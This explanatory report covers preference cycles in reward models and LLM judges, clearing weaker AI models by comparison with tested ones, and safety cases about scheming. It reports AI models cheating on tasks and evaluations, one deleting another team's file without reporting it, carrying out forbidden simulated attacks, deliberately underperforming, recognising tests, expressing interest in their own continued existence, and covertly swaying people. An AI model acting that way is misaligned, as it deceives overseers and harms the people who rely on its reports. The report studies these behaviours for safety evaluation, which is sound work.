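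Now suppose three people rank three answers.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair, so it doesn't reflect any of the three majorities.

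*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, because the score differences *s*_A − *s*_B, *s*_B − *s*_C and *s*_C − *s*_A always sum to zero. In our example, each log odds is 0.69, so the sum is 2.08. The paper also shows that when the condition fails, the fitted scores can reverse the order people would choose on careful reflection. Scores fitted to a lopsided cycle can also reverse the results of direct comparisons.

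| Comparison, 100 judgements each | Observed | Predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 40% |
| B beats C | 60% | 40% |
| C beats A | 90% | 70% |

C has the most total wins, so the fit ranks C first, B second and A last. That reverses two of the three direct results. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that B is better than A, though 60 percent of the judgements comparing the two favoured A.

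### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to a wide range of instructions. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three models' answers, its verdicts were intransitive for 4 to 8 percent of the instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive for 21 to 23 percent. A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

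Later studies found similar rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the verdicts formed cycles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

A judge can have a low average rate of cycles and still be very inconsistent on a few documents. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 sets of three summaries per document. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of these sets were cycles, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. Mistral-Small-3.1 had the 4.1 percent rate. If its cycles had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 90 percent of the documents, but they affected only half, and the worst document had 17. Eight items can produce at most 20 cycles, and coin tosses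 would produce 14 on average, so the judge's ranking for that document was practically worthless.

Many cycles come from the order in which the judge sees the answers. For over 96 percent of the instructions Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference between at least one pair of answers depended on their order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) removed every verdict that changed when the two summaries were swapped. Cycles then made up at most 1.7 percent of the remaining sets of three, and four of the eight combinations tested had none. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference, and Xu and colleagues suggest it used different criteria for different pairs. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes the same cause in people, who may compare one pair on price and another on quality.

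A judge can be bad and still never produce a cycle, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that draws a random order and makes every comparison agree with it. Its verdicts contain no cycles, but each run produces a new random ranking. In the paper's tests on ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment, Llama's verdicts contained the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. The paper recommends measuring both cycles and changes between runs.

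### Effects on rankings, and repairs

AlpacaEval, a popular test of language models, saves work by comparing every model with a single baseline model. For 20 models, this takes 19 comparisons per instruction instead of 190. This design also makes cycles impossible to detect, because the judge never compares the other models with each other. Xu and colleagues repeated the ranking with each of the 20 models as the baseline, and only 20 percent of the models kept the same position throughout.

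There were no outright cycles between whole models after averaging over all the instructions and showing each pair of answers in both orders. The ranking still shifted because the sizes of the wins were inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent.

Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results reduced the dependence on a baseline and raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0 to 96.4 percent, after a correction for answer length. Xu and colleagues then reduced the number of comparisons with a method similar to binary search. It places a new model among 20 others by comparing it with five opponents, and gives nearly the same ranking. The method again assumes transitivity when choosing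 opponents, which is reasonable for averages over many instructions but riskier for a single instruction.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts produced 17 to 44 percent fewer cycles than choosing the order at random. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the effect of order but produced more cycles. Gupta and Kumar also tried reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, but the resulting rankings agreed no better with human ratings overall. They recommend sending the documents with cycles to people instead.

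The problem is more serious for the reward models that developers use in training. These usually give each answer a single Bradley–Terry score, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that such scores can't represent cycles. If the training data combine the preferences of Ana, Ben and Cara, the reward model can't represent what the majority wants. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes filtering intransitive preferences out of the data used to train judges. Filtering makes sense if those preferences are mistakes, but here it would discard a real disagreement between people.

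*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) instead gives each answer several numbers, which lets the reward model represent a cycle. Developers who use such a model still have to choose which answer to reward, because each of the three loses to another by two votes to one.

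## Can testing the stronger model clear the weaker one?

Developers rank whole models as well as tasks and answers. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, specialists must spend time trying to get such help from it. Developers have good reason not to do this for every release. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Instead of repeating the tests each time, a developer can test one model thoroughly and use it as the reference model for others that seem no more capable.

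### What Google's model cards infer

A *model card* is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. Google's cards also report on its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines *critical capability levels* at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without added protections. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment.

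Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) makes this inference directly. Google had tested Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached no critical level. Flash is "less capable" than Pro, so Google relied on Pro's results and judged Flash acceptable to release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) cards use more careful wording. Both state that the new model lacks "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the framework's domains compared with a reference model. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the reference is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the company describes as its most generally capable model at the time. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it is Gemini 3.7 Flash, released a month before Gemini 3.8 Flash.

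| New model | Reference model | Reason for relying on the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | the new model is less capable |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | no material increase in the framework's domains |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | no material increase in the framework's domains |

Google did test all three new models in other ways. Automated tests measured how often each model broke content rules in English, in other languages and in response to images, and how often it refused harmless requests. Specialists from outside the development team also tried to make each model misbehave. All three models met the company's requirements for child safety. The tests found some declines. Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on the multilingual safety test, although Google's reviewers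 judged that the declines in its automated tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor.

For the two 2026 models, Google also cites "assessments" that compared them with their reference models in the dangerous domains. The cards don't give the scores, so readers can't tell how large an increase Google would have counted as material. The results table for 3.5 Flash-Lite compares it with its predecessor and with two rivals' small models, but not with 3.1 Pro.

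The wording for 3.8 Flash also differs from how Google promoted the model. Plumb (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as describing "significant leaps" over 3.7 Flash in software engineering, multi-step reasoning and tasks the model carries out on its own. Both descriptions can be true, because the framework measures dangerous abilities, not general usefulness. But programming skill helps with cyberattacks and AI research, two of the domains where Google found no material increase. Readers would need to see the comparison itself to judge whether the improvements extended to those domains.

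### Alert thresholds

The reasoning is safer if the reference model is well below the dangerous level, because the new model can then be somewhat stronger than expected without reaching it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) applies this by setting an *alert threshold* significantly below each critical level. If a tested model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Google calls this an "approximate continuity assumption". It also tests early when capabilities jump exceptionally.

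This rule can clear models stronger than the reference, so it relies on an assumed limit on the speed of progress rather than a ranking from strong to weak. Suppose the critical level is 100 on some scale and the alert threshold is 80. A reference model that scores 79 justifies clearing its successors only if none of them scores more than about 27 percent higher before the next tests.

Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of this rule. Tests of Gemini 2.0 had given the company confidence that 2.5 Pro would stay below the critical levels. It did, but the March 2025 version reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks. When Google updated the model in May, it therefore repeated some of the cyber tests and relied on the March results for everything else. The March version had solved 21 of the 48 challenges in the repeated set, and the May version solved 22.

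The update also shows how hard it can be to say which of two models is stronger. The May version was better at generating code, scoring 75.6 percent on one test compared with 70.4 percent for the March version. It was slightly worse on most of the other tests that Google ran on both, including competition maths, where the score fell from 86.7 to 83.0 percent.

Gemini 3.7 Flash later served as a reference model although it had reached the alert thresholds for CBRN and cyberattacks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), some expert testers obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of two CBRN scenarios. Google judged the model still below the critical level for CBRN because its average scores were modest and experts had to steer it towards certain details. It also did not reach the critical level for cyberattacks.

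Under the 2025 rule, these results could not have cleared the next model in either domain. Google updated its framework in April 2026, so that rule may no longer apply in the same form. Either way, the case for 3.8 Flash's safety in those two domains depends on Google's unpublished comparison with 3.7 Flash. That comparison has less margin for error than a comparison with a model below the alert thresholds would.

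### Rules at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in the EU

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a ranking of models to determine when an analysis is due. Under version 3.4, in force since July, the company publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly available models. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

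A model that doesn't meet this trigger still appears in the next regular report, so the ranking delays the public analysis by some months but doesn't replace it. Within a report, Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies the grouping. The policy sets no figure for "significantly", so the company decides what counts.

OpenAI's equivalent, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, applies to every leading model OpenAI plans to release. It applies to small updates and *distilled* models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI therefore presumes that a distilled model is no more dangerous than the original until something suggests otherwise.

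The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most detailed conditions. Its chapter on safety and security lets a developer classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, and then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk.

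The requirement to score no higher on any benchmark is much stricter than a requirement to be weaker overall. If the two models were equally capable, and chance alone decided which one scored higher on each of ten benchmarks, the new model would score lower on all ten only about once in 1,000 comparisons. For this reason, the code has to allow small differences. It also lets developers disregard minor capability increases that don't materially raise the risk.

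### Weaker overall, stronger in one domain

A developer who clears a model because it is weaker overall must assume that it is also weaker in each dangerous domain, or at least that it doesn't cross the critical level in any of them. The example below, with a critical level of 100 in both domains, shows how that assumption can fail.

| | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | 60 | 45 |
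| **Cyberattacks** | 90 | 102 |
| **Average** | 75 | 73.5 |

The new model has the lower average, but it is above the critical level for cyberattacks. Such an exception becomes more likely as the number of domains grows. If a generally weaker model has a 10 percent chance of being stronger than the reference in each of five independent domains, it has a 41 percent chance of being stronger in at least one.

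Published scores give some idea of how common exceptions are. The model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash compares it with 3.6 Flash on 19 measures besides an overall index. The newer model did better on 17 and was 0.7 points worse on the other two, both from a chart-reading test. This is good evidence for ranking two successive models from one family, but Google chose the tests, and none directly measures a dangerous ability.

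The ranking is much less reliable between families. The same card gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 a higher overall score than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Flash scores higher on several tests.

| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 52 | 55 |
| Long software tasks | 48.6% | 53.8% |
| Biology research tasks | 76.1% | 80.1% |
| Bioinformatics problems that people find difficult | 41.2% | 34.1% |
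| Expert questions in many subjects | 51.2% | 31.0% |

The two biology tests give conflicting rankings of these models, so "better at biology" may be too broad a category to rank them by. No developer has used Claude Sonnet 5's test results to clear a Gemini model, but a regulator who exempted every model below a certain overall score would routinely make this kind of comparison.

Exceptions also occur between a large model and a smaller one from the same generation. In its safety assessment, Google called Gemini 3 Flash less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. When it released Flash, however, Google reported that the model had solved 78 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while Pro had solved 76.2 percent. The difference is small and may be due to chance. Gemini 3.7 Flash later did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's tests of situational awareness,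 which measure how well a model understands its own circumstances. Google had tested 3.7 Flash in full, so it did not have to infer the model's abilities from its product line.

Developers can also create an exception on purpose. Alongside the ordinary 3.8 Flash, Google released a version optimised for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which Pichai called the company's most capable cybersecurity model. Further training had raised that ability far above what a general ranking of Google's models would suggest. Someone else who can retrain a model may be able to do the same, so a general score from before the retraining is weak evidence of what the retrained model can do.

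### When larger models do worse

Researchers have also looked for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), by McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, reports on a public contest that collected 11 such sets of tasks. In one, the instructions gave a familiar symbol or word a new meaning, and larger models were more likely to keep using the old meaning because they had learned it more thoroughly.

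Some of these reversals disappeared as models grew further. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested a larger model on the same 11 sets and found that performance kept getting worse on only four. On six, it got worse up to a certain size and then improved. These models are long out of date, and the contest rewarded people for finding exceptions, so we can't use the results to estimate how common exceptions are. They do show that a smaller model can systematically succeed where a larger one fails, not just by chance.

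### Small steps that add up

Small increases in capability can compound into a large one. If each new model is 5 percent more capable than the last, the tenth new model is about 63 percent more capable than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no single step looks important.

Measurement error makes each step easy to miss. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the original model solves 40 percent of them. The next model should solve 42 percent, but two models' scores have to differ by about ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An evaluator who compares each model with the one before it could honestly report "no significant increase" ten times in a row. By then the success rate would have risen to 65 percent, and a comparison with the original model would clearly show the difference.

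The remedy is to compare every new model with the last one that went through the full tests. All three of Google's cards do this. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, is compared with 3.7 Flash, which had a full assessment. If Google cleared a later model by comparing it only with 3.8 Flash, the comparison would miss the change from 3.7 to 3.8, which was never fully tested. To prevent this, the EU code normally requires a reference model to have gone through the full risk assessment itself. Anthropic's trigger also refers to models whose risks the company has analysed, but a brief analysis published with a new model counts, so small changes could still add up if each analysis relied mainly on the one before.

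A margin below the critical level leaves room for a limited number of successive improvements. If the alert threshold is 80, the critical level is 100, and each new model is 5 percent better than the last, a model just under the threshold can have four successors before the fifth crosses the critical level. How long that takes depends on the pace of releases. Plumb notes that 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash release in six weeks. At that pace, five releases would take ten weeks, so a testing interval that was short enough when models came out twice a year may now be too long.

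### Cheaper models get more attempts

A weaker model can also be more useful to an attacker because it costs less. In late 2026, text from Gemini 3.7 Flash costs a quarter as much as text from Gemini 4 Neon, at $0.75 and $3 per million tokens of input and $3.75 and $15 per million tokens of output. (A *token* is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

Suppose a stronger model succeeds at a harmful task in 25 percent of attempts and a weaker one in 10 percent. If the weaker model costs a quarter as much per attempt, an attacker can run it four times for the same money. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts works is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. The weaker model is then the better choice if the attacker can tell which attempt worked, for example by trying a password on an account. If every failed attempt risks discovery, the stronger model may still be the better choice.

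This matters when the developer has cleared the reference model because its success rate was low, but not when neither model can do the task at all. A low success rate per attempt for the expensive reference model does not guarantee a low success rate per dollar for the cheaper, weaker one.

### When the reference model's results are wrong

If a developer underestimates the reference model, the mistake carries over to every model the developer clears by comparison. This can happen when a reference model refuses dangerous requests in a test and so seems unable to help, while a weaker model that refuses less often may give the help it can. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing models without their safeguards. For example, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes switching off the filters that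 normally block forbidden cyber activity to see what the model would attempt.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was being tested, although it couldn't get around the test's restrictions. The CBRN risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance. If a reference model hid an ability, a weaker model with less of that ability could still have enough to be dangerous, and nobody would have tested the weaker model.

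Cheating causes the opposite error, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. Overestimating a model is cautious when evaluators are assessing only that model, but it can mislead them when they use the model as a reference for another. Suppose the reference solves 30 percent of the tasks properly and gets credit for another 15 percent by cheating, so it scores 45 percent. A new model that solves 40 percent and never cheats appears weaker, though it can do more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests attempted it at least some of the time. AISI reviews the records by hand so that cheating does not inflate the scores it publishes. A developer who compares two models needs to do the same for both.

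### Does good conduct follow the ranking?

Evidence about what a model *can* do may not apply to what it *tends* to do, and vice versa. The security company Gray Swan measures what models tend to do in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of these tests gives 20 models ordinary computer tasks and records how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a model that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

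| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so an overseer who tested only Neon and assumed that the older, weaker Flash would cheat no more often would have been wrong. The estimates are imprecise, but chance can't explain the 55-point gap. Even if each of the 25 scenarios had produced only one yes-or-no result, the margin of error for Flash would be about 19 points in either direction.

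These figures measure conduct, while the claims in Google's cards are about dangerous capabilities. A high rate of cheating does not show that Gemini 3.8 Flash could help make a weapon, and it does not contradict Google's conclusion that the model is unlikely to reach a critical level. Google also did not use Neon to clear 3.8 Flash, which came out more than two months before Neon. The tracker shows only that the same kind of inference would fail badly if applied to conduct.

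The opposite assumption, that stronger models behave better, isn't safe either. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and concluded that the details of a model's training have a large influence. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Yet the later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The two tests measure different kinds of misconduct, so a model's rank on one may not predict its rank on the other. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they work with, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the top seven places for not cheating.

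Developers therefore need to test each model's conduct directly. Google does this for harmful content, but none of the five automated tests reported in the card for 3.8 Flash measures cheating on computer tasks. A model working unsupervised can do harm by cheating even if it has none of the abilities that the framework tracks.

### Does failure at high effort mean failure at low effort?

Many models let users choose how much computation to use on an answer, and each setting behaves somewhat like a separate model. An evaluator who tests only the highest setting assumes that the model can't do anything at a lower setting that it can't do at the highest.

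This is usually a good guide to averages, as Kelly and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon in maths. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Gema, Hägele and colleagues, describes tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one, the model has to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, after reading an irrelevant remark about the probability that the apple is a certain variety. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more such details distracted them. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better, but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. Longer reasoning also led models to give weight to misleading patterns in data that they had ignored at first.

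Besides the effect on accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own continued existence when it reasoned for longer. Overseers should therefore be careful about assuming that a model's conduct at one level of effort will be the same at another.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce such failures, but a similar reversal has appeared on a test of practical work. Artificial Analysis ran Gemini 4 Neon on GDP.pdf, which measures how well models understand professional documents. The model scored 33.4 percent at high effort and 28.0 percent at the higher "xhigh" setting, even though its overall score across all tests was best at xhigh.

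These two figures give a minimum number of violations if we treat each as the share of tasks solved in one run. The model scored 5.4 points higher at high effort than at xhigh, so it must have solved at least 5.4 percent of the tasks at high and failed them at xhigh. It failed 72 percent of the tasks at xhigh, so at least 7.5 percent of those failures (5.4 ÷ 72) were on tasks it solved with less effort. The true share may be much higher, because each task solved only at xhigh must be offset by an additional task solved only at high. Some of these differences could be chance, and repeated runs at both settings would show how many.

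The ranking of models also depends on effort. A strong model at its lowest effort setting may do worse than a weaker model at its highest, so a failure by the strong model at low effort supports no conclusion about the weaker one at high effort. A report that the stronger model failed therefore means little unless the evaluator also says how much effort the model was allowed.

Testing only the highest setting also doesn't save much. Suppose a model has four settings, each costing four times as much to test as the one below: $1,000, $4,000, $16,000 and $64,000, or $85,000 in total. Skipping the lower three saves $21,000, about a quarter of the total. An evaluator worried about a dangerous ability could test the two lowest settings as well for $5,000, less than 8 percent of the cost of testing the highest.

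## What happens to a safety case when its ordering fails?

A developer who clears a weaker model by comparison still needs a reason to believe the reference model is safe. That reason is often an inability argument. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. To show that a model lacks these abilities, developers test it on proxy tasks and rely on an ordering to connect those tasks to the harm.

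### From a safe task to a dangerous one

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the standard inability argument in six steps:

1. A *red team*, a group that plays the part of an attacker, lists ways in which users or the model could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out anything on the list.
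3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the proxy tasks for as long as the developer deploys it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with real users and with the model itself.

Step 2 contains the ordering assumption, which is that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. Steps 3 to 5 concern only the proxy tasks, and steps 1 and 6 concern only the list of strategies. If step 2 is false, the test results can all be correct and still give no reason to think the model is safe.

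Clymer and colleagues give the example of an AI system that copies itself across the internet and earns money until it has substantial resources. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A system that can't do this seems unlikely to support itself. But it might earn money in some other way, or persuade a person to open the account, so failing the proxy task wouldn't show that it can't support itself.

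A proxy therefore has to be easier than the dangerous task, whatever method a model uses. Evaluators who make a proxy more demanding to be thorough can weaken the argument, because more of the models that fail it will be able to do the dangerous task.

### Dividing the step into claims

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows what a developer would have to argue to defend step 2. In its example, someone without technical skills wants to find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next category of attacker. The proxies are two sets of security puzzles, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.

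The template divides the adequacy of these proxies into two claims and an assumption:

- **Task choice:** the puzzles are a strong indicator of whether the model could help in a realistic setting.
- **Thresholds:** the pass mark separates scores that would be useful to a real attacker from scores that would not.
- **Completeness:** if the tasks and thresholds are adequate, nothing else about the proxies matters. Goemans and colleagues leave this as an assumption without evidence.

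Either claim can fail while the other holds. Suppose the puzzles are a perfect guide to ability, the pass mark is 60 percent, and the model scores 50 percent. If real apprentices score only 40 percent, the model has already reached their level, and the developer has wrongly recorded that it failed. To set the mark properly, evaluators need to know how people at each skill level score on the same puzzles with only internet search. Goemans and colleagues suggest experiments and expert estimates, but note that study participants may not have a real attacker's motives. They also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

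The template makes a second ordering assumption higher up, that a model that can't help with the easiest routes to harm is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This lets developers test only those routes. It infers failure on hard tasks from failure on easy ones, an inference that was least accurate for the strongest models in ConsisEval. If the assumption were wrong, it would do more damage than a single bad proxy, because the safety case would lose its support for every route the developer decided not to test.

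### How much a failed proxy lowers the risk

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning it could do the dangerous task. The model then fails the proxy. Harmless models fail it 95 percent of the time, and we assume at first that dangerous models fail it 20 percent of the time.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. Of these, 20 dangerous models and 855 harmless ones would fail the proxy. Failing therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 2.3 percent (20 of 875). If half of the dangerous models failed the proxy, the chance would fall only to 5.5 percent (50 of 905).

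| How often dangerous models fail the proxy | Chance that a model which failed it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Never (the ordering always holds) | 0% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% (as often as harmless models) | 10% |

The developer sees the same test result in every row. The rows differ in how often dangerous models violate the ordering, and the developer can't learn that from testing one model.

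To bring the chance below 0.1 percent, the developer would need to know that dangerous models fail the proxy less than about 0.9 percent of the time. Showing this directly would take about 350 dangerous models that all passed the proxy, by the arithmetic for spot checks. Nobody has that many dangerous models, so the figure has to come from expert judgement or from experience with safe tasks.

The starting estimate also matters. If the developer thinks a much stronger successor has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, a failure on the 20 percent proxy still leaves a 17 percent chance. The result that was enough to clear last year's model may therefore not be enough to clear its successor.

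### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming when used inside the company.

The argument claims that a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and *stealth* (the ability to act against its overseers without being noticed) at the level of the most skilled people to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm by scheming.

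Phuong and colleagues set the threshold for stealth high because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. They reasoned that an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. To show that the model fell short, they used five proxy tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Phuong and colleagues also listed many of the argument's weaknesses. An AI system might act too fast for people to respond, have more opportunities than any employee, or have a superhuman skill that its reviewers can't follow, and so need less stealth. To save money, a company might supervise it less closely than its staff. The tests might be too hard or too specific, and few people had taken them for comparison. Better tools might later improve a model's results, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test.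 They still expected the case to hold in the near future.

### The external review

In April 2026, six reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

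Each reviewer first read the case alone. The team then searched every step for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim may be false or unsupported by its evidence. They also worked out their own routes to severe harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three *counter-cases*, which are arguments that the safety case had not established its conclusion.

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests rely on the same ability, which is to notice that a setting blocks a task and change it. The other two each test something different, so the eleven amount to about three separate tests.

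In the example above, suppose a model fails all eleven tests, and dangerous models fail each one half the time. If the results were independent, the chance that the model is dangerous would fall from 10 percent to about one in 10,000. If the eleven tests amount to only three independent ones, it falls only to 1.6 percent, which is over 160 times as high.

The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The table above uses the same comparison, but the reviewers gave their verdicts in words because they considered numerical estimates too subjective. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the measured abilities on these tests. They found only "weak confirmation" of the claims that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in deployment.

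The two verdicts differ because of the proxy step. A model that understands its situation may fail an awareness test because it gives up too soon or uses tools badly. In deployment, it may also learn about its situation from its instructions, its stored memory or earlier sessions, but most of the tests covered a single session. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim and two were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected.

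### The counter-cases

In one counter-case, the reviewers argue that test results of this kind can't support such a strong conclusion. They point to the overlap between tests, and also note that engineers who build systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion. No known method can demonstrate this just by observing a system's behaviour from outside. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion tests without a failure.

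Another counter-case concerns the safety case's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found accidents in which a single approved change did enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

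The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while the safety case is about deliberate and covert action. But if reviewers can approve a disastrous change by mistake, a scheming model might only need to submit one that looks ordinary. The ordering would then fail at a different point, because the tests might correctly show that a model lacks top human-level stealth and the model could still cause the harm without it.

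The remaining objection is that no test of a model is enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. Results for one version may not apply to the next, the testing software may have faults, and commercial pressure may weaken oversight after the safety case is complete.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. They praised its clear structure and open publication, and said its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

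Google DeepMind has since given this argument a more limited role. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeats the reasoning about stealth and awareness, and states that the newer model solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. But it describes the research as nascent and does not tie these results to explicit criteria for accepting a risk.

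Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework adds a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A model that reaches this level can still qualify for release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if the company judges that the model very probably lacks the tendencies that would make it harmful. The argument is then about the model's conduct instead of its ability. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that it isn't clear which evaluations would determine whether a model has reached the new level.

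### Training on the proxy and repeating it

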